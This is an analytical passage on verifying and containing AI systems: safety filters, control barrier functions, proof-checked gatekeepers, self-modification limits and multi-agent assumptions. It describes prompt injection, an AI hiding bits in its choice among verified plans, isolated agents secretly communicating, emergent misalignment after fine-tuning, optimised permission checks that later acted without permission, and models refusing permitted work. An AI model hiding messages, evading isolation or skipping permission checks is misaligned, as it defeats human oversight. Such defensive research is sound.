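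Even a perfect judge of an agent's text may miss an unsafe action. The payments agent from earlier can write "Transfer complete" with or without a person's approval, so the readout has to include the approval record as well as the text.

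## Whether a small verified component can bound a large unverified one

If a bank's own software rejects every transfer that lacks a person's approval, no unapproved transfer can go through, whatever the bank's payments agent writes. The analyst then has to verify the approval check, which may be a few hundred lines of code, but not the language model. Control engineers have long protected machines in this way, and several research groups want to do the same for AI systems far more capable than a payments agent.

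### A simple controller behind a clever one

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the *Simplex architecture* in the 1990s so that engineers could get the performance of a complicated controller without having to trust it. A Simplex system has an advanced controller, a simple backup controller that engineers have verified, and a switch between them. At each step, the switch checks whether the backup could still keep the machine safe after one more step under the advanced controller. If it couldn't, the backup takes over immediately.

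The car in the earlier example can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It is 50 metres from a wall and travelling at 20 metres per second, and the advanced controller is about to hold that speed for another second. The car would then be 30 metres from the wall and need 40 metres to stop, so the switch hands over to the backup, which brakes and stops the car 10 metres short. A switch that checked ten times a second could wait another 0.4 seconds before handing over, and the car would still stop 2 metres short. More frequent checks therefore let the advanced controller keep control for longer without making the system less safe.

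*Shielding* applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Before training, the engineer builds a small finite model of the surroundings and uses backward analysis to find which actions could lead to an unsafe state. The shield then blocks those actions during and after training.

Suppose a tank overflows above 10 units of water. An open valve adds between 1 and 3 units a minute, and once open it has to stay open for at least two minutes. If the valve opens at a level of 7, the water can't pass 10 in the first minute, but it could reach 13 after two. The shield therefore allows the learner to open the valve only at a level of 4 or below. Within that limit the learner can experiment freely, even early in training, when its choices are close to random.

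### Control barrier functions

A shield needs a finite list of states. For continuous motion, engineers use a *control barrier function*, a function h of the state that is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge. The controller may choose any input that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. The margin h may shrink, but only in proportion to what is left of it. It follows that h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), which is always above zero, so a system that starts safe stays safe.

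Let h be a vehicle's distance from a wall and v the speed at which it approaches. Then dh/dt = −v, and the condition becomes v ≤ αh. With α = 0.5 per second, the vehicle may approach at up to 10 metres per second when it is 20 metres away and up to 1 metre per second when it is 2 metres away. If a learned controller commands 15 metres per second at 20 metres, the filter reduces this to 10. If it commands 6, the filter changes nothing. Even if the controller always commanded full speed, a vehicle starting from 20 metres would be about 13 centimetres from the wall after ten seconds.

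In most machines, the input enters the dynamics linearly, as in x′ = f(x) + g(x)u. The barrier condition is then a linear inequality in u, so a computer can quickly find the permitted input closest to the learned controller's output.

The proof does not depend on how the learned controller works, so it holds however large the controller is and whatever actions it outputs. This approach therefore avoids the problem of analysing a huge model. The difficulty is instead in justifying the assumptions about everything else.

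### What the proof needs

The engineer must know the dynamics. The rule v ≤ αh assumes that the car can change speed instantly. At 40 metres it permits 20 metres per second, and following it from there would require braking at 10 metres per second squared, twice what the car can manage. A valid barrier must account for the brakes, as the earlier value function V = d − v²/10 does. At 50 metres and 20 metres per second, V is 10. If V may shrink at no more than 0.5V per second, the car must brake at 3.75 metres per second squared or more.

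Finding such a function is a reachability problem, so the limit of about five dimensions for grid methods still applies, but to the car and not to the network that drives it. The dynamics also include timing. If the simple filter set a new speed only every three seconds, it would permit 10 metres per second at 20 metres from the wall, and the car would hit the wall before the next update. Engineers can cover known errors by adding a margin, as in robust control.

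The filter also has to measure the state. If the distance sensor reads 1 metre too far, the filter still allows a speed of 0.5 metres per second when the vehicle touches the wall. Subtracting a metre from every reading fixes this, as long as the error never exceeds a metre.

Someone has to specify the unsafe set. The vehicle's unsafe set includes only the wall, so the filter would not stop it from running over a child in its path.

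Finally, the learned controller must have no way around the filter. If it can send commands directly to the motor, a correct proof about the filter does not make the system safe. On a computer, the operating system has to block such routes, and there is good evidence that it can. The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, decides which programs may use which memory and devices, and its developers have proved that it does so correctly. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan of a programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), cites tests by the US defence research agency DARPA in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. The tests used real vehicles, including a manned helicopter.

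### Filters for language models and agents

*CBF-LLM* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2024) applies a barrier condition to text. Two of the requirements are easier to meet for text than for a car. The dynamics are known exactly, because each step adds one token, and the filter can read the whole text. Choosing h is the hard part. An engineer can measure a car's distance to a wall, but nobody has a formula for how far a sentence is from being offensive, so *CBF-LLM* uses a score from RoBERTa, a smaller language model trained to classify text.

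The filter computes the score the text would have after each possible next token. If the current score is 0.8 and α is 0.5, it removes every token that would take the score below 0.4, and the main model, Llama 3, chooses from the rest. In the experiments, this steered the text as intended and reduced the number of interventions needed.

The inequality guarantees that RoBERTa's score stays positive as long as some candidate token passes, but it doesn't rule out harmful sentences that RoBERTa scores highly. The learned classifier replaces the proven barrier, so the result is only as reliable as the classifier, as with the output judges discussed earlier.

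*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) applies control theory to the consequences of an agent's actions instead of its words. The researchers use reinforcement learning to train a guardrail that predicts whether the agent is heading for a disaster it can still avoid. When an action looks too risky, the guardrail substitutes a safer one, since a driving agent that refuses to act may cause a crash. In simulated driving and online commerce, the guardrails steered agents away from collisions and bankruptcy while preserving task performance. But the guardrail's value function is learned, as in DeepReach, so these tests provide evidence of safety but don't prove it.

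Other designs check an agent's actions against written rules. In *AgentSpec* (2025), Wang, Poskitt and Sun let users write rules that consist of a trigger, a condition and a response, such as asking the user before the agent deletes files. The rules prevented unsafe actions in over 90% of the cases with code-writing agents and in all the tests with embodied agents, such as household robots. Each check took milliseconds. When OpenAI's model o1 wrote the rules for the embodied agents, about 96% of the actions the rules flagged were risky, but the rules missed about 29% of the risky actions, and even perfect enforcement can't prevent actions that no rule covers.

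CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues describe in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is the design that comes closest to a proven barrier. A *prompt injection* is an instruction hidden in outside text, such as a command in a web page to forward the user's e-mail. In CaMeL, a language model turns the user's request into a small program before seeing any outside text. An ordinary interpreter then runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from, so it can refuse to send a private document to an address that came from a stranger's web page. With this protection, the system completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test set, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

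That guarantee doesn't involve a classifier, because the rule concerns where data came from rather than what it means. It covers attacks by third parties but not harmful requests from the user.

A short program can check approvals, balances, addresses and the origin of data against exact records. A filter on the shared account would also stop the two purchasing agents from overdrawing it, because it checks the combined balance, which neither agent sees. No such record exists for whether a message is deceptive, and every filter for deception so far relies on a learned judge.

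### Guaranteed Safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a much more ambitious version in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their framework combines a world model, a specification and a *verifier*. The verifier is a program that checks proofs that the AI's output meets the specification in the world model. The framework doesn't involve proving anything about the large model's weights.

For an electricity grid, the world model might give ranges for demand, wind and equipment failures. The specification might require that no line carries more current than its rating. An AI system proposes a plan for the next hour, with a proof that it meets the specification for every combination of values in those ranges. If the verifier accepts the proof, the plan takes effect. Otherwise a conservative backup runs the grid, as in Simplex.

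The world model can be an over-approximation, which bounds what could happen without predicting what will. For example, a bound of 50 degrees on an electrical transformer's temperature may be all the proof needs, provided the bound is true. Supporters also accept guarantees that hold with a stated probability or for a limited time. If a guarantee lasts an hour and the AI can't produce a new proof before it expires, control passes to the backup.

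Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro make the general case for this approach in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They argue that a sufficiently powerful AI will find any flaw in the systems around it, so those systems are safe only if they have no flaws, which only a proof can establish. Finding a proof may require superhuman skill, but checking one is simple and takes little computation. An untrusted AI can therefore write the proof, while a small trusted program checks it. Their examples include computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area, and DNA synthesis machines that can't make certain pathogens.

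The argument is convincing for computers that face attack over a network, where flaws are common and attackers search for them. But it shows only that people would need such proofs, not that every system worth protecting has one.

A verified plan could also contain a hidden message. If 1,024 plans all pass the check, an AI can send 10 bits, perhaps to another copy of itself, by choosing one of them. Supporters suggest requiring a proof that the accepted solution is the only valid one. The AI could then only give that solution or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit each time. This works for problems whose specification can single out one answer, for example by asking for the cheapest plan and settling ties alphabetically, but not for tasks like writing an essay.

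Supporters restrict their claims to AI systems that are too dangerous to interact with directly but not capable enough to discover and exploit new laws of physics. The world model might omit the physics that a more capable AI would exploit.

### The objection that the difficulty only moves

Proving that software obeys its specification is very different from proving that an action harms nobody. NASA's engineers used formal verification on software for the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. They could show that the program would not fail because of certain coding errors, but they did not prove that the lander would survive the landing. By one estimate, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave most of the risk.

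In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used software testing tool, applies this distinction to Guaranteed Safe AI. He says its supporters have not solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", and they still have to convince him that the world model matches the world. He would rather they spent the time listing what could go wrong and working out why it would or wouldn't. He also thinks the weights of even a small language model are far beyond the reach of formal verification.

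Supporters agree with him about the weights but say they never intended to verify them. They defend the world model by arguing that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that they at least write theirs down for others to inspect. They also propose a monitor that compares the world model's predictions with what happens and switches to the backup if the two differ.

A monitor helps only if it detects the disagreement early enough. Suppose the car's brakes have worn and can slow it at only 3 metres per second squared instead of 5. From 20 metres per second, the car needs about 67 metres to stop. If the monitor first detects the weak brakes during an emergency stop 40 metres from the wall, it is too late, because the backup relies on the same brakes. A brake test at the start of the journey would have caught the problem, but only if someone had anticipated worn brakes.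 Hatfield-Dodds is right that the difficulty moves into the world model. It may still be easier to handle there, because an engineer can test brakes, while nobody knows how to test a trillion weights for bad intentions.

DNA synthesis is the most disputed example. Critics say that predicting whether an arbitrary sequence would harm people would require simulating a virus inside a human body over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds thinks the proposal calls for something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

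Omohundro replies that he and Tegmark never proposed such a prediction. Under their proposal, a board of biologists would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would come with a proof that it makes only those. The problem is then to show that software and hardware meet a specification, which engineers know how to approach. The biologists would still have to judge which sequences are harmful, and if they permitted a harmful one by mistake, even a perfectly verified machine could make it.

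Another reply is to cover new sequences with an over-approximation. An analyst would reject every sequence that encodes a protein that could help a virus enter a human cell. She wouldn't have to simulate the body, though she would also reject some useful gene therapies. This problem is much smaller, but current biology can't reliably check every protein for this ability. The check would also miss other harmful sequences, such as one that encodes a poison.

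Critics also doubt that anyone could measure the world accurately enough to start the calculation. A map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. Supporters answer that a proof about bounds does not need exact starting values, as the invariant sets in earlier examples illustrate. That is correct for systems whose possible states stay within useful bounds. Supporters themselves exclude systems dominated by chaos and systems that depend on particular people's decisions. They also don't expect to guarantee that a chatbot is safe, because natural language is too open for a formal specification. This is a large concession for an AGI that spends much of its time talking to people. They see better prospects in electricity grids, supply chains and software.

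Another problem is confirming that a proof describes the machine actually in use. A buyer can check every line of a proof and still not know whether her device matches it, or whether a factory added a hidden circuit. Supporters would use cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware, so that the buyer would only have to trust whoever makes and inspects the hardware. Ammann lists this problem among the questions that the ARIA programme still has to answer.

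Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that people would keep to AI systems that only answer questions or write verified tools. Somebody would soon turn such a system into an agent with a few lines of code that ask it for the best action, send the answer to a robot, and repeat. Omohundro would protect the infrastructure as well, so that power stations and DNA synthesisers reject unproven commands from any AI. The protection would then depend on how many dangerous machines have such a gatekeeper, because an attacker needs only one without it.

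### What AI-written proofs have changed

In 2024, critics expected AI to help with proofs but doubted that it would do so in time or help with modelling, which is harder. Since then, the effort needed to produce proofs has begun to fall quickly.

Donaldson (2026), who turned mainly to software testing after years of struggling to make formal methods scale, describes how much work proofs used to take. The seL4 microkernel has 8,700 lines of C, and the proof that it meets its specification runs to about 165,000 lines. Updating the proof for one new feature took about a person-year. ARIA's call for research proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), puts the original verification at roughly 27 person-years.

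Language models suit proof writing because their mistakes do little damage or, as ARIA's call puts it, "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". People or AI systems write proofs in a program called a *proof assistant*, and a small trusted part of it, the kernel, checks each step. If a model writes a false step, the kernel rejects it and the model tries again.

The call cites a benchmark of 12,504 specifications, for which models had to write programs and prove them correct. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools find much of the proof automatically, but on only 27% in the proof assistant Lean. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, a thesis that Tegmark supervised, Yao (2026) gave newer models a search tool for Lean's library and let them revise their attempts. With up to 50 calls to the model per task, GPT-5.4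 solved 95.0% of 423 Lean specifications from the same benchmark. The two Lean figures suggest that proof search is no longer the main obstacle for problems of this size. They come from different sets of tasks and different methods, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much the models themselves improved.

Benchmark tasks come with a finished specification, and most are far smaller than an operating system. Yao concludes that the field needs harder tests drawn from modern code. Donaldson's experience is consistent with the benchmark results. He used AI to complete a sizeable proof in Lean without having used Lean before, and he dates this improvement in AI to the models of late 2025. He also expects AI to help repair proofs when the code changes, which would remove one of the oldest objections to formal verification.

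He is less hopeful about automatic methods that search a system's states, because a clever language model can't reduce the number of states. The undecidability results also still hold. A kernel can't detect a mistake in the specification, either. If a programmer asks for a proof that a sorting program returns numbers in ascending order but forgets to require that they be the numbers it was given, a program that always returns an empty list passes. If AI writes both the program and the proof, a person may never look closely enough to notice. Ammann likewise expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions, and wants better tools for people to audit them.

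In his current project, Keystone, Donaldson plans to build verified software for running language models with colleagues at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL. The specification is unusually clear, because a transformer's calculation is a well-defined mathematical function of its weights and the preceding tokens. If the project succeeds, it could rule out errors that leak one customer's data to another who shares the same chip. But the proof would not restrict what the model writes, so software that runs the model correctly could still output instructions for making a poison.

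### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest publicly documented test of these ideas is ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed and which has been running since mid-2024. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could manage systems such as electricity grids and supply chains under mathematical guarantees, and so persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers.

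That plan has changed considerably. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems to write models and proofs, because general models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of these skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work to tools for writing and checking formal models. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA also dropped the planned second phase of physical applications in favour of cybersecurity, because developers had released powerful AI with dangerous uses more openly than the programme had assumed.

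Ammann, who became director in 2026, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient instead. This change is little evidence about whether the mathematics works, but it weakens the case for Guaranteed Safe AI as a way to contain AGI, because gatekeepers provide no protection unless developers use them.

The results so far are mostly preparatory. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists theory projects on subjects such as probability, specification languages and certificates for neural controllers, some finished and others still running. On its programme page, ARIA features an application to medicine supply chains. The team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of their processes and identified promising uses, and is now working with companies to build and test systems. ARIA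 does not report on that page that any AI system is running a supply chain under a proven guarantee.

The cybersecurity call offers £20 million, mainly for three to six teams that will build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. In each eight-week cycle, a team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, independent attackers then spend a week trying to break it, and the team spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing a harder target. The earliest projects were due to start on 1 September 2026, so their first cycle would end in late October. The programme ends in 2027.

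ARIA includes the attackers because it accepts that a specification may be incomplete and that an attack may take a form nobody modelled. The call excludes social engineering, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical eavesdropping on hardware. ARIA estimates that the attacks it covers, which work purely by sending data to flawed code, account for 30% to 40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks.

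Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration in late 2025 was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Such a firewall would block the attacks in its specification whether they came from a person or from an AI that nobody had analysed. It would not stop an attacker who persuaded a waterworks employee to open the valves, because that attack need not pass through the firewall.

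## Whether a guarantee survives learning and interaction

A proof applies only to the version of a system that was analyzed. Engineers can redo the proof for software that changes a few times a year, but an AGI might learn from every task, rewrite its own tools and interact with other systems that are also changing.

A reachability proof assumes fixed dynamics, a known set of starting states and a known set of inputs. Retraining a model changes its dynamics, but the developer decides when to retrain, so she can repeat the analysis before releasing the new weights.

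Self-modification also changes the dynamics, but the system itself chooses the change. The analyst has to consider every version the system could turn itself into, which is a reachability problem whose states are programs. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) makes a similar point about learning systems, that the whole family of systems the agent can reach must stay statistically safe.

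Memory changes the agent's starting state but not its dynamics. A proof that the payments agent always asks for approval may assume that each task begins with an empty memory. If the agent saved a note last week that a manager had approved all payments to one supplier, it starts from a state the proof doesn't cover. The analyst can include the memory in the state, but then the proof has to hold for every note the agent might have saved.

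Other agents can change the inputs a system receives. Suppose a proof about a payments agent assumes that a supplier's software sends only invoices. If the supplier replaces that software with an agent that also sends instructions, the proof no longer applies, even though nobody has changed the payments agent.

### A theorem about self-modification

Gumbau Mezquita claims to prove that no guarantee can reliably survive self-modification. In the proof, self-modification is a rule Φ that takes a program x and returns its next version, Φ(x). The rule always finishes, and what the next version does depends only on what x does, not on how its code is written. A safety property *persists* for x if x and Φ(x) are both safe or both unsafe. The theorem states that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every x whether the property persists.

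The proof applies Rice's theorem to persistence instead of safety. Persistence depends only on what a program does, so the theorem applies if some programs have it and others don't. The conditions ensure this by requiring that a program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe and stays unsafe, and that at least one safe program becomes unsafe.

The first condition, read literally, excludes properties such as "never prints a customer's address", because a silent program satisfies them. But the same argument works if silent programs count as safe and stay safe.

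Gumbau Mezquita concludes in a corollary that no algorithm can take a program already known to be safe and decide whether its next version will be safe. This doesn't follow. Suppose the rule replaces every program with one that never outputs anything. All the conditions hold, yet the next version of a safe program is always unsafe, so an algorithm can always answer no. Persistence is undecidable under this rule only because deciding it would also require deciding whether the current program is safe.

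The conclusion does hold for some other rules. Suppose a program is safe if it answers "ok" to question 0, and each update makes it answer question 0 the way it previously answered question 1. For any program M, we can write another that answers "ok" to question 0 immediately but runs M before answering "ok" to question 1. This program is safe now, and its next version is safe if and only if M halts. The halting problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can forecast safety for all programs under this rule.

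Gumbau Mezquita goes further and argues that a certificate can last only if the system has stopped changing what it computes, and that such a system is no longer general. But a rule could put any new code the AI proposes behind the same approval check, so that the versions could keep changing forever without any of them making an unapproved transfer. This rule falls outside the theorem because it never turns a safe program into an unsafe one. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricted rules can fall outside the theorem but says that they sacrifice some capacity for self-improvement. The theorem doesn't settle how much, which is an engineering question.

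### Changes that arrive with a proof

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* proposed a strict restriction of this kind, under which a program may change any of its code, but only after proving that the change is beneficial. A designer concerned with safety could instead require proof that the new version meets a fixed specification and cannot bypass the checker. If the first version is safe and each safe version can install only a safe successor, every version is safe.

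Gumbau Mezquita objects that nobody can recompute a certificate before the change, when it is needed to decide whether to allow the change. But the proposed version is a file, and a checker can examine the file and its proof before anyone runs it. The checker doesn't have to determine whether every change is safe, since it can reject any change without a valid proof. The system has to wait for the check, and it loses safe changes that nobody manages to prove safe.

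Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, study this loss for *gates*, automatic procedures that accept or reject a proposed update. They prove that no gate can accept every real improvement and nothing else. For any gate, they construct an update that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. Randomising the gate's decisions doesn't help, and hiding its code only makes such an update harder to find. A gate that requires proofs never accepts a bad update, provided its proof system is sound, but it misses infinitely many real improvements. The theorem doesn't establish whether an engineer would want any of these, so the result may be less serious than it sounds.

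Many developers use time-limited tests instead of proofs. A time limit stops the troublesome update, which runs out of time before it can finish running the gate. But Moser and colleagues show that a series of accepted updates can still make a system worse. Suppose a program solves ten tasks, all too slowly for the test's time limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes it solve one task quickly and stop solving another. After five updates, its score has risen from 0 to 5, but it can solve only five tasks instead of ten. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), which describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps versions that do well on benchmarks, warns that such a loop could amplify misalignment over generations if the benchmarks don't capture safety. A proof against a fixed specification prevents this kind of drift only for harms that the specification includes.

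The case for proof is strongest when a system modifies itself many times. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* explains that the aim is to prevent each self-modification from adding an independent risk of catastrophe. Otherwise, small risks would add up over many modifications, as they do over many steps in stochastic control.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) limits the total risk without proofs by testing each change more strictly than the last. With a total error budget of 5%, attempt number k may have an error probability of 5%/[k(k + 1)], which is 2.5% for the first attempt and 0.83% for the second. These probabilities never add up to more than 5%, however many attempts follow. Stricter tests need more evidence. To have a 90% chance of confirming a real improvement of one percentage point, a simple version of the test needs about 236,000 comparisons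 on the first attempt and 502,000 on the hundredth. The guarantee applies to the average score on a fixed distribution of tasks, so it has the same weakness against attackers as the random dialogues in GenCtrl.

Wu and colleagues also require the tests and the error-budget record to stay outside the part that the system may modify. An agent that relies on its own reasoning to approve a successor also faces what *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) calls the *Löbian obstacle*. Suppose the successor will act only on statements that it can prove in the agent's own logic. To approve it, the agent would have to prove that everything this logic proves is true. Löb's theorem implies that no consistent logic of the relevant kind can prove this about itself, so the agent can't justify even obviously safe rewrites. *Understanding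 Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which agents that weigh probabilities can keep their properties. A fixed external checker avoids much of the difficulty because people, rather than the agent, decide to trust its logic.

The difficulty of requiring proofs depends on what changes. Proofs about ordinary code are getting easier to produce as AI systems get better at writing them. But nobody can yet prove much about the weights of a large language model, so a designer who required proofs for changes to the weights today would have to freeze them. The system could still gain new tools and memories, but it could no longer learn through training.

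### Supervisors that also change

Gumbau Mezquita argues that neither a fixed algorithm nor a second AGI can certify an AGI's future correctness. A supervisor that can audit an AGI must be an AGI itself, so its own future correctness is just as undecidable. Adding a third AGI to watch the second doesn't solve the problem, because the last supervisor in the chain is always unverified.

The argument assumes that every supervisor modifies itself. Gumbau Mezquita explains why supervisors need the power of a general programming language, but this doesn't show that they must modify themselves. A proof checker can stay the same for years, however capable the systems that write the proofs become.

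Gumbau Mezquita also argues that any weaker supervisor must have blind spots, because for every finite set of test inputs, some program behaves well on those inputs and badly on others. That claim about programs is true, but the conclusion depends on assuming that every practical verifier checks only a program's outputs on finitely many inputs. A verifier that analyzes a system's dynamics can cover infinitely many states, as the proof of the Lorenz system's trapping region does with a few lines of algebra.

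The regress does apply to supervisors that learn. If a developer uses one language model to monitor another and retrains the monitor every month, any guarantee about the monitor needs renewing every month.

### How proven adaptive controllers failed

Control engineers dealt with changing systems long before AI developers did. An *adaptive controller* adjusts itself while it runs, so the engineer doesn't need to know the machine's exact parameters. By around 1980, engineers had proved that many such controllers were stable.

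A small example shows how these proofs work. Let x′ = ax + u, where a is constant but unknown. The controller applies u = −kx and increases k, called the *gain*, at the rate x². Now let V = x² + (k − a − 1)². Its rate of change is

V′ = 2(a − k)x² + 2(k − a − 1)x² = −2x².

V never increases, so x and k stay bounded, and x settles at zero whatever the value of a.

Suppose a is 1, but the model leaves out two details. The motor responds to commands through two successive lags of a tenth of a second each, and a constant force of 1 pushes on the system. With these lags, the system is stable only if the gain k is between 1 and about 16.2. The force makes x settle near 1/(k − 1) instead of zero, so x² stays positive and the gain keeps rising. If the gain starts at 5, it passes 16.2 after about 19 minutes, and the system begins to oscillate with growing amplitude. Without the lags, x would have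 stayed small however high the gain rose.

*Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) showed that real adaptive schemes had this weakness. Certain oscillating commands, or small disturbances in the measured output, could drive the gain up until the neglected fast dynamics destabilised the machine. Rohrs's thesis, *Adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, examined the main families of adaptive controllers in continuous and discrete time. The editor of the journal version (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) noted that the paper had prompted discussion among specialists for years, and added a commentary by Karl Åström.

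Engineers then looked for stronger guarantees. *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, a later MIT thesis, notes that the foundations date from the early 1980s but that practically meaningful stability margins long remained an open problem. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues solved this problem in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* for linear systems whose dynamics don't change over time, provided the controller can measure the full state. Their method uses *projection*, which keeps the adjustable parameters within fixed limits. In the example, if the engineer capped the gain at 10, the system would remain stable despite the lags, and x would settle near 1/9. But she would have to know in advance that 10 is high enough for any possible a and low enough for the lags.

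Sceptics can fairly point out that the machines could become unstable even though the original proofs were correct. The adaptation itself changed the system until a harmless omission became dangerous, and the same could easily happen to an AI system that learns. Perrier's side can reply that mathematical analysis found the fault and later repaired it. But the repair took decades even for linear systems with measurable states, and it depended on limits that nobody knows how to set for a language model.

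### What small updates do to AI systems

*Fine-tuning*, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, can change behaviour beyond the subject of those examples, which makes a guarantee harder to maintain. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model on insecure code could make it misaligned on unrelated subjects. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. What a model learns from an update can therefore depend on the intention the examples imply, which an analyst can't determine from the code alone.

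*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Such rates depend strongly on which questions the researchers ask. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes competing explanations for such broad generalisation and concludes that the cause is still an open question.

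*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traces the behaviour to a small set of directions in the model's activations that were present before fine-tuning. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. If a few measurable quantities accounted for most of the danger, an analyst could use them as an abstraction of the model and try to bound them instead of billions of weights. But a rate of zero on a set of test questions does not bound the model's behaviour on other inputs, and other kinds of misbehaviour may depend on other directions.

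Updates can also fail later, when conditions change. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly optimise small programs that check permissions. The initial program checked permission before every action. One optimisation stored the answer and checked again only when the user's access token changed, which needed fewer checks and passed every test. The researchers then introduced delegated permissions, which someone else could withdraw without changing the token. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 now acted without permission, while the initial programs still worked correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to refuse permitted work instead, and Qwen3 Coder's remained correct.

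A gate that required proofs could have accepted the stored answers too, since they were correct as long as every withdrawal changed the token. The fault was in the world model, so the operator has to recheck the running program whenever the environment changes, even if the program's code hasn't. In 22 of 48 further runs by Zhang and colleagues, the selection procedure kept an unsafe program because of its old test scores, although the archive contained a correct one. Updating the scores fixed all 22 on the original tests, but independent tests still found three unsafe programs among the 48. Rejecting bad updates was not enough either, because when every candidate failed, a rule that kept the current program left a known failure running. The failure ended only when the system paused or switched to a program that passed the current tests.

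### Verifying a network again

After a weight update, a verifier can reuse part of the old proof. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) presents IVAN, a tool that records which case splits were useful in that proof and tries them first on the new network, but always computes a new verdict. For the earlier network y = ReLU(x + 0.5) − 2ReLU(x), which is unsafe if y reaches 0.6, the successful proof split the inputs at x = 0. If training changes the 2 to 2.1, the same split immediately proves the new network safe. If training changes the 0.5 to 0.65, the split leads directly to the failure, because y is 0.65 at x = 0.

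On fully connected and convolutional networks, IVAN was 2.4 times faster on average (geometric mean) than a verifier that started afresh, and up to 43 times faster. Each further undecided unit can double the work in the worst case, so a speed-up of 2.4 lets the verifier handle about one more unit in the same time, and a speed-up of 43 about five more. This makes it faster to re-verify frequently updated networks that verifiers can already handle, but it does little to make language models feasible to verify. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) and *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) instead reuse work across related questions about the same network.

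An analyst can also prove a whole family of networks safe in advance. The example belongs to the family y = ReLU(x + b) − cReLU(x). If b is positive and c is at least 1, the maximum of y is b, so every such network with b below 0.6 is safe. A developer could continue training without a new proof as long as b and c stayed within these limits. Projection in adaptive control uses the same idea and has the same drawback, which is that training may never reach better settings outside the limits. For a large network, nobody knows which limits would guarantee anything useful.

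### Agents that rely on one another

Analysing several interacting agents as one system quickly becomes too much work. *Assume-guarantee reasoning* divides the task. The analyst proves each agent safe under stated assumptions about the others, then checks that the others satisfy those assumptions. If one agent changes, the analyst only has to show that the new version is still safe and still satisfies the assumptions made about it, and the proofs about the other agents remain valid.

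The method can go wrong when the assumptions are circular. In the earlier example, two purchasing agents share $1,000. The analyst proves that agent A spends at most $500 if agent B does, and that B spends at most $500 if A does. These proofs don't rule out an overdraft. If each agent spends $600, both guarantees still hold, because each applies only if the other agent stays within $500.

Making each promise depend only on what happened earlier fixes this. Suppose the agents buy one at a time, and each purchase keeps the buyer's total within $500 as long as both agents' totals were within $500 before it. Both totals start at zero, so the first purchase leaves them within the limit, and so does every later one.

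Even a valid argument fails if it relies on a false assumption about the outside world. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate. If a safety proof had treated them as separate systems, its main assumption would have been false.

Where possible, an analyst should rely on assumptions that some mechanism enforces. For example, the filter on the shared account works whether or not the agents keep their promises. Isolation needs a verified barrier, because an instruction not to communicate does not stop agents from communicating.

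Some sceptics doubt that any set of barriers could be enough in the long run. Ellen's *Fundamental Controllability Limits* describes a research field that aims to verify whether an AGI's repeated interactions with its surroundings converge on unsafe conditions that no control method can prevent. The entry gives definitions and goals but no proof. It defines "long term" as over a thousand years in practice, so even a successful proof might not rule out guarantees that last an hour and then have to be renewed.

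## What safety claims about AGI can rest on

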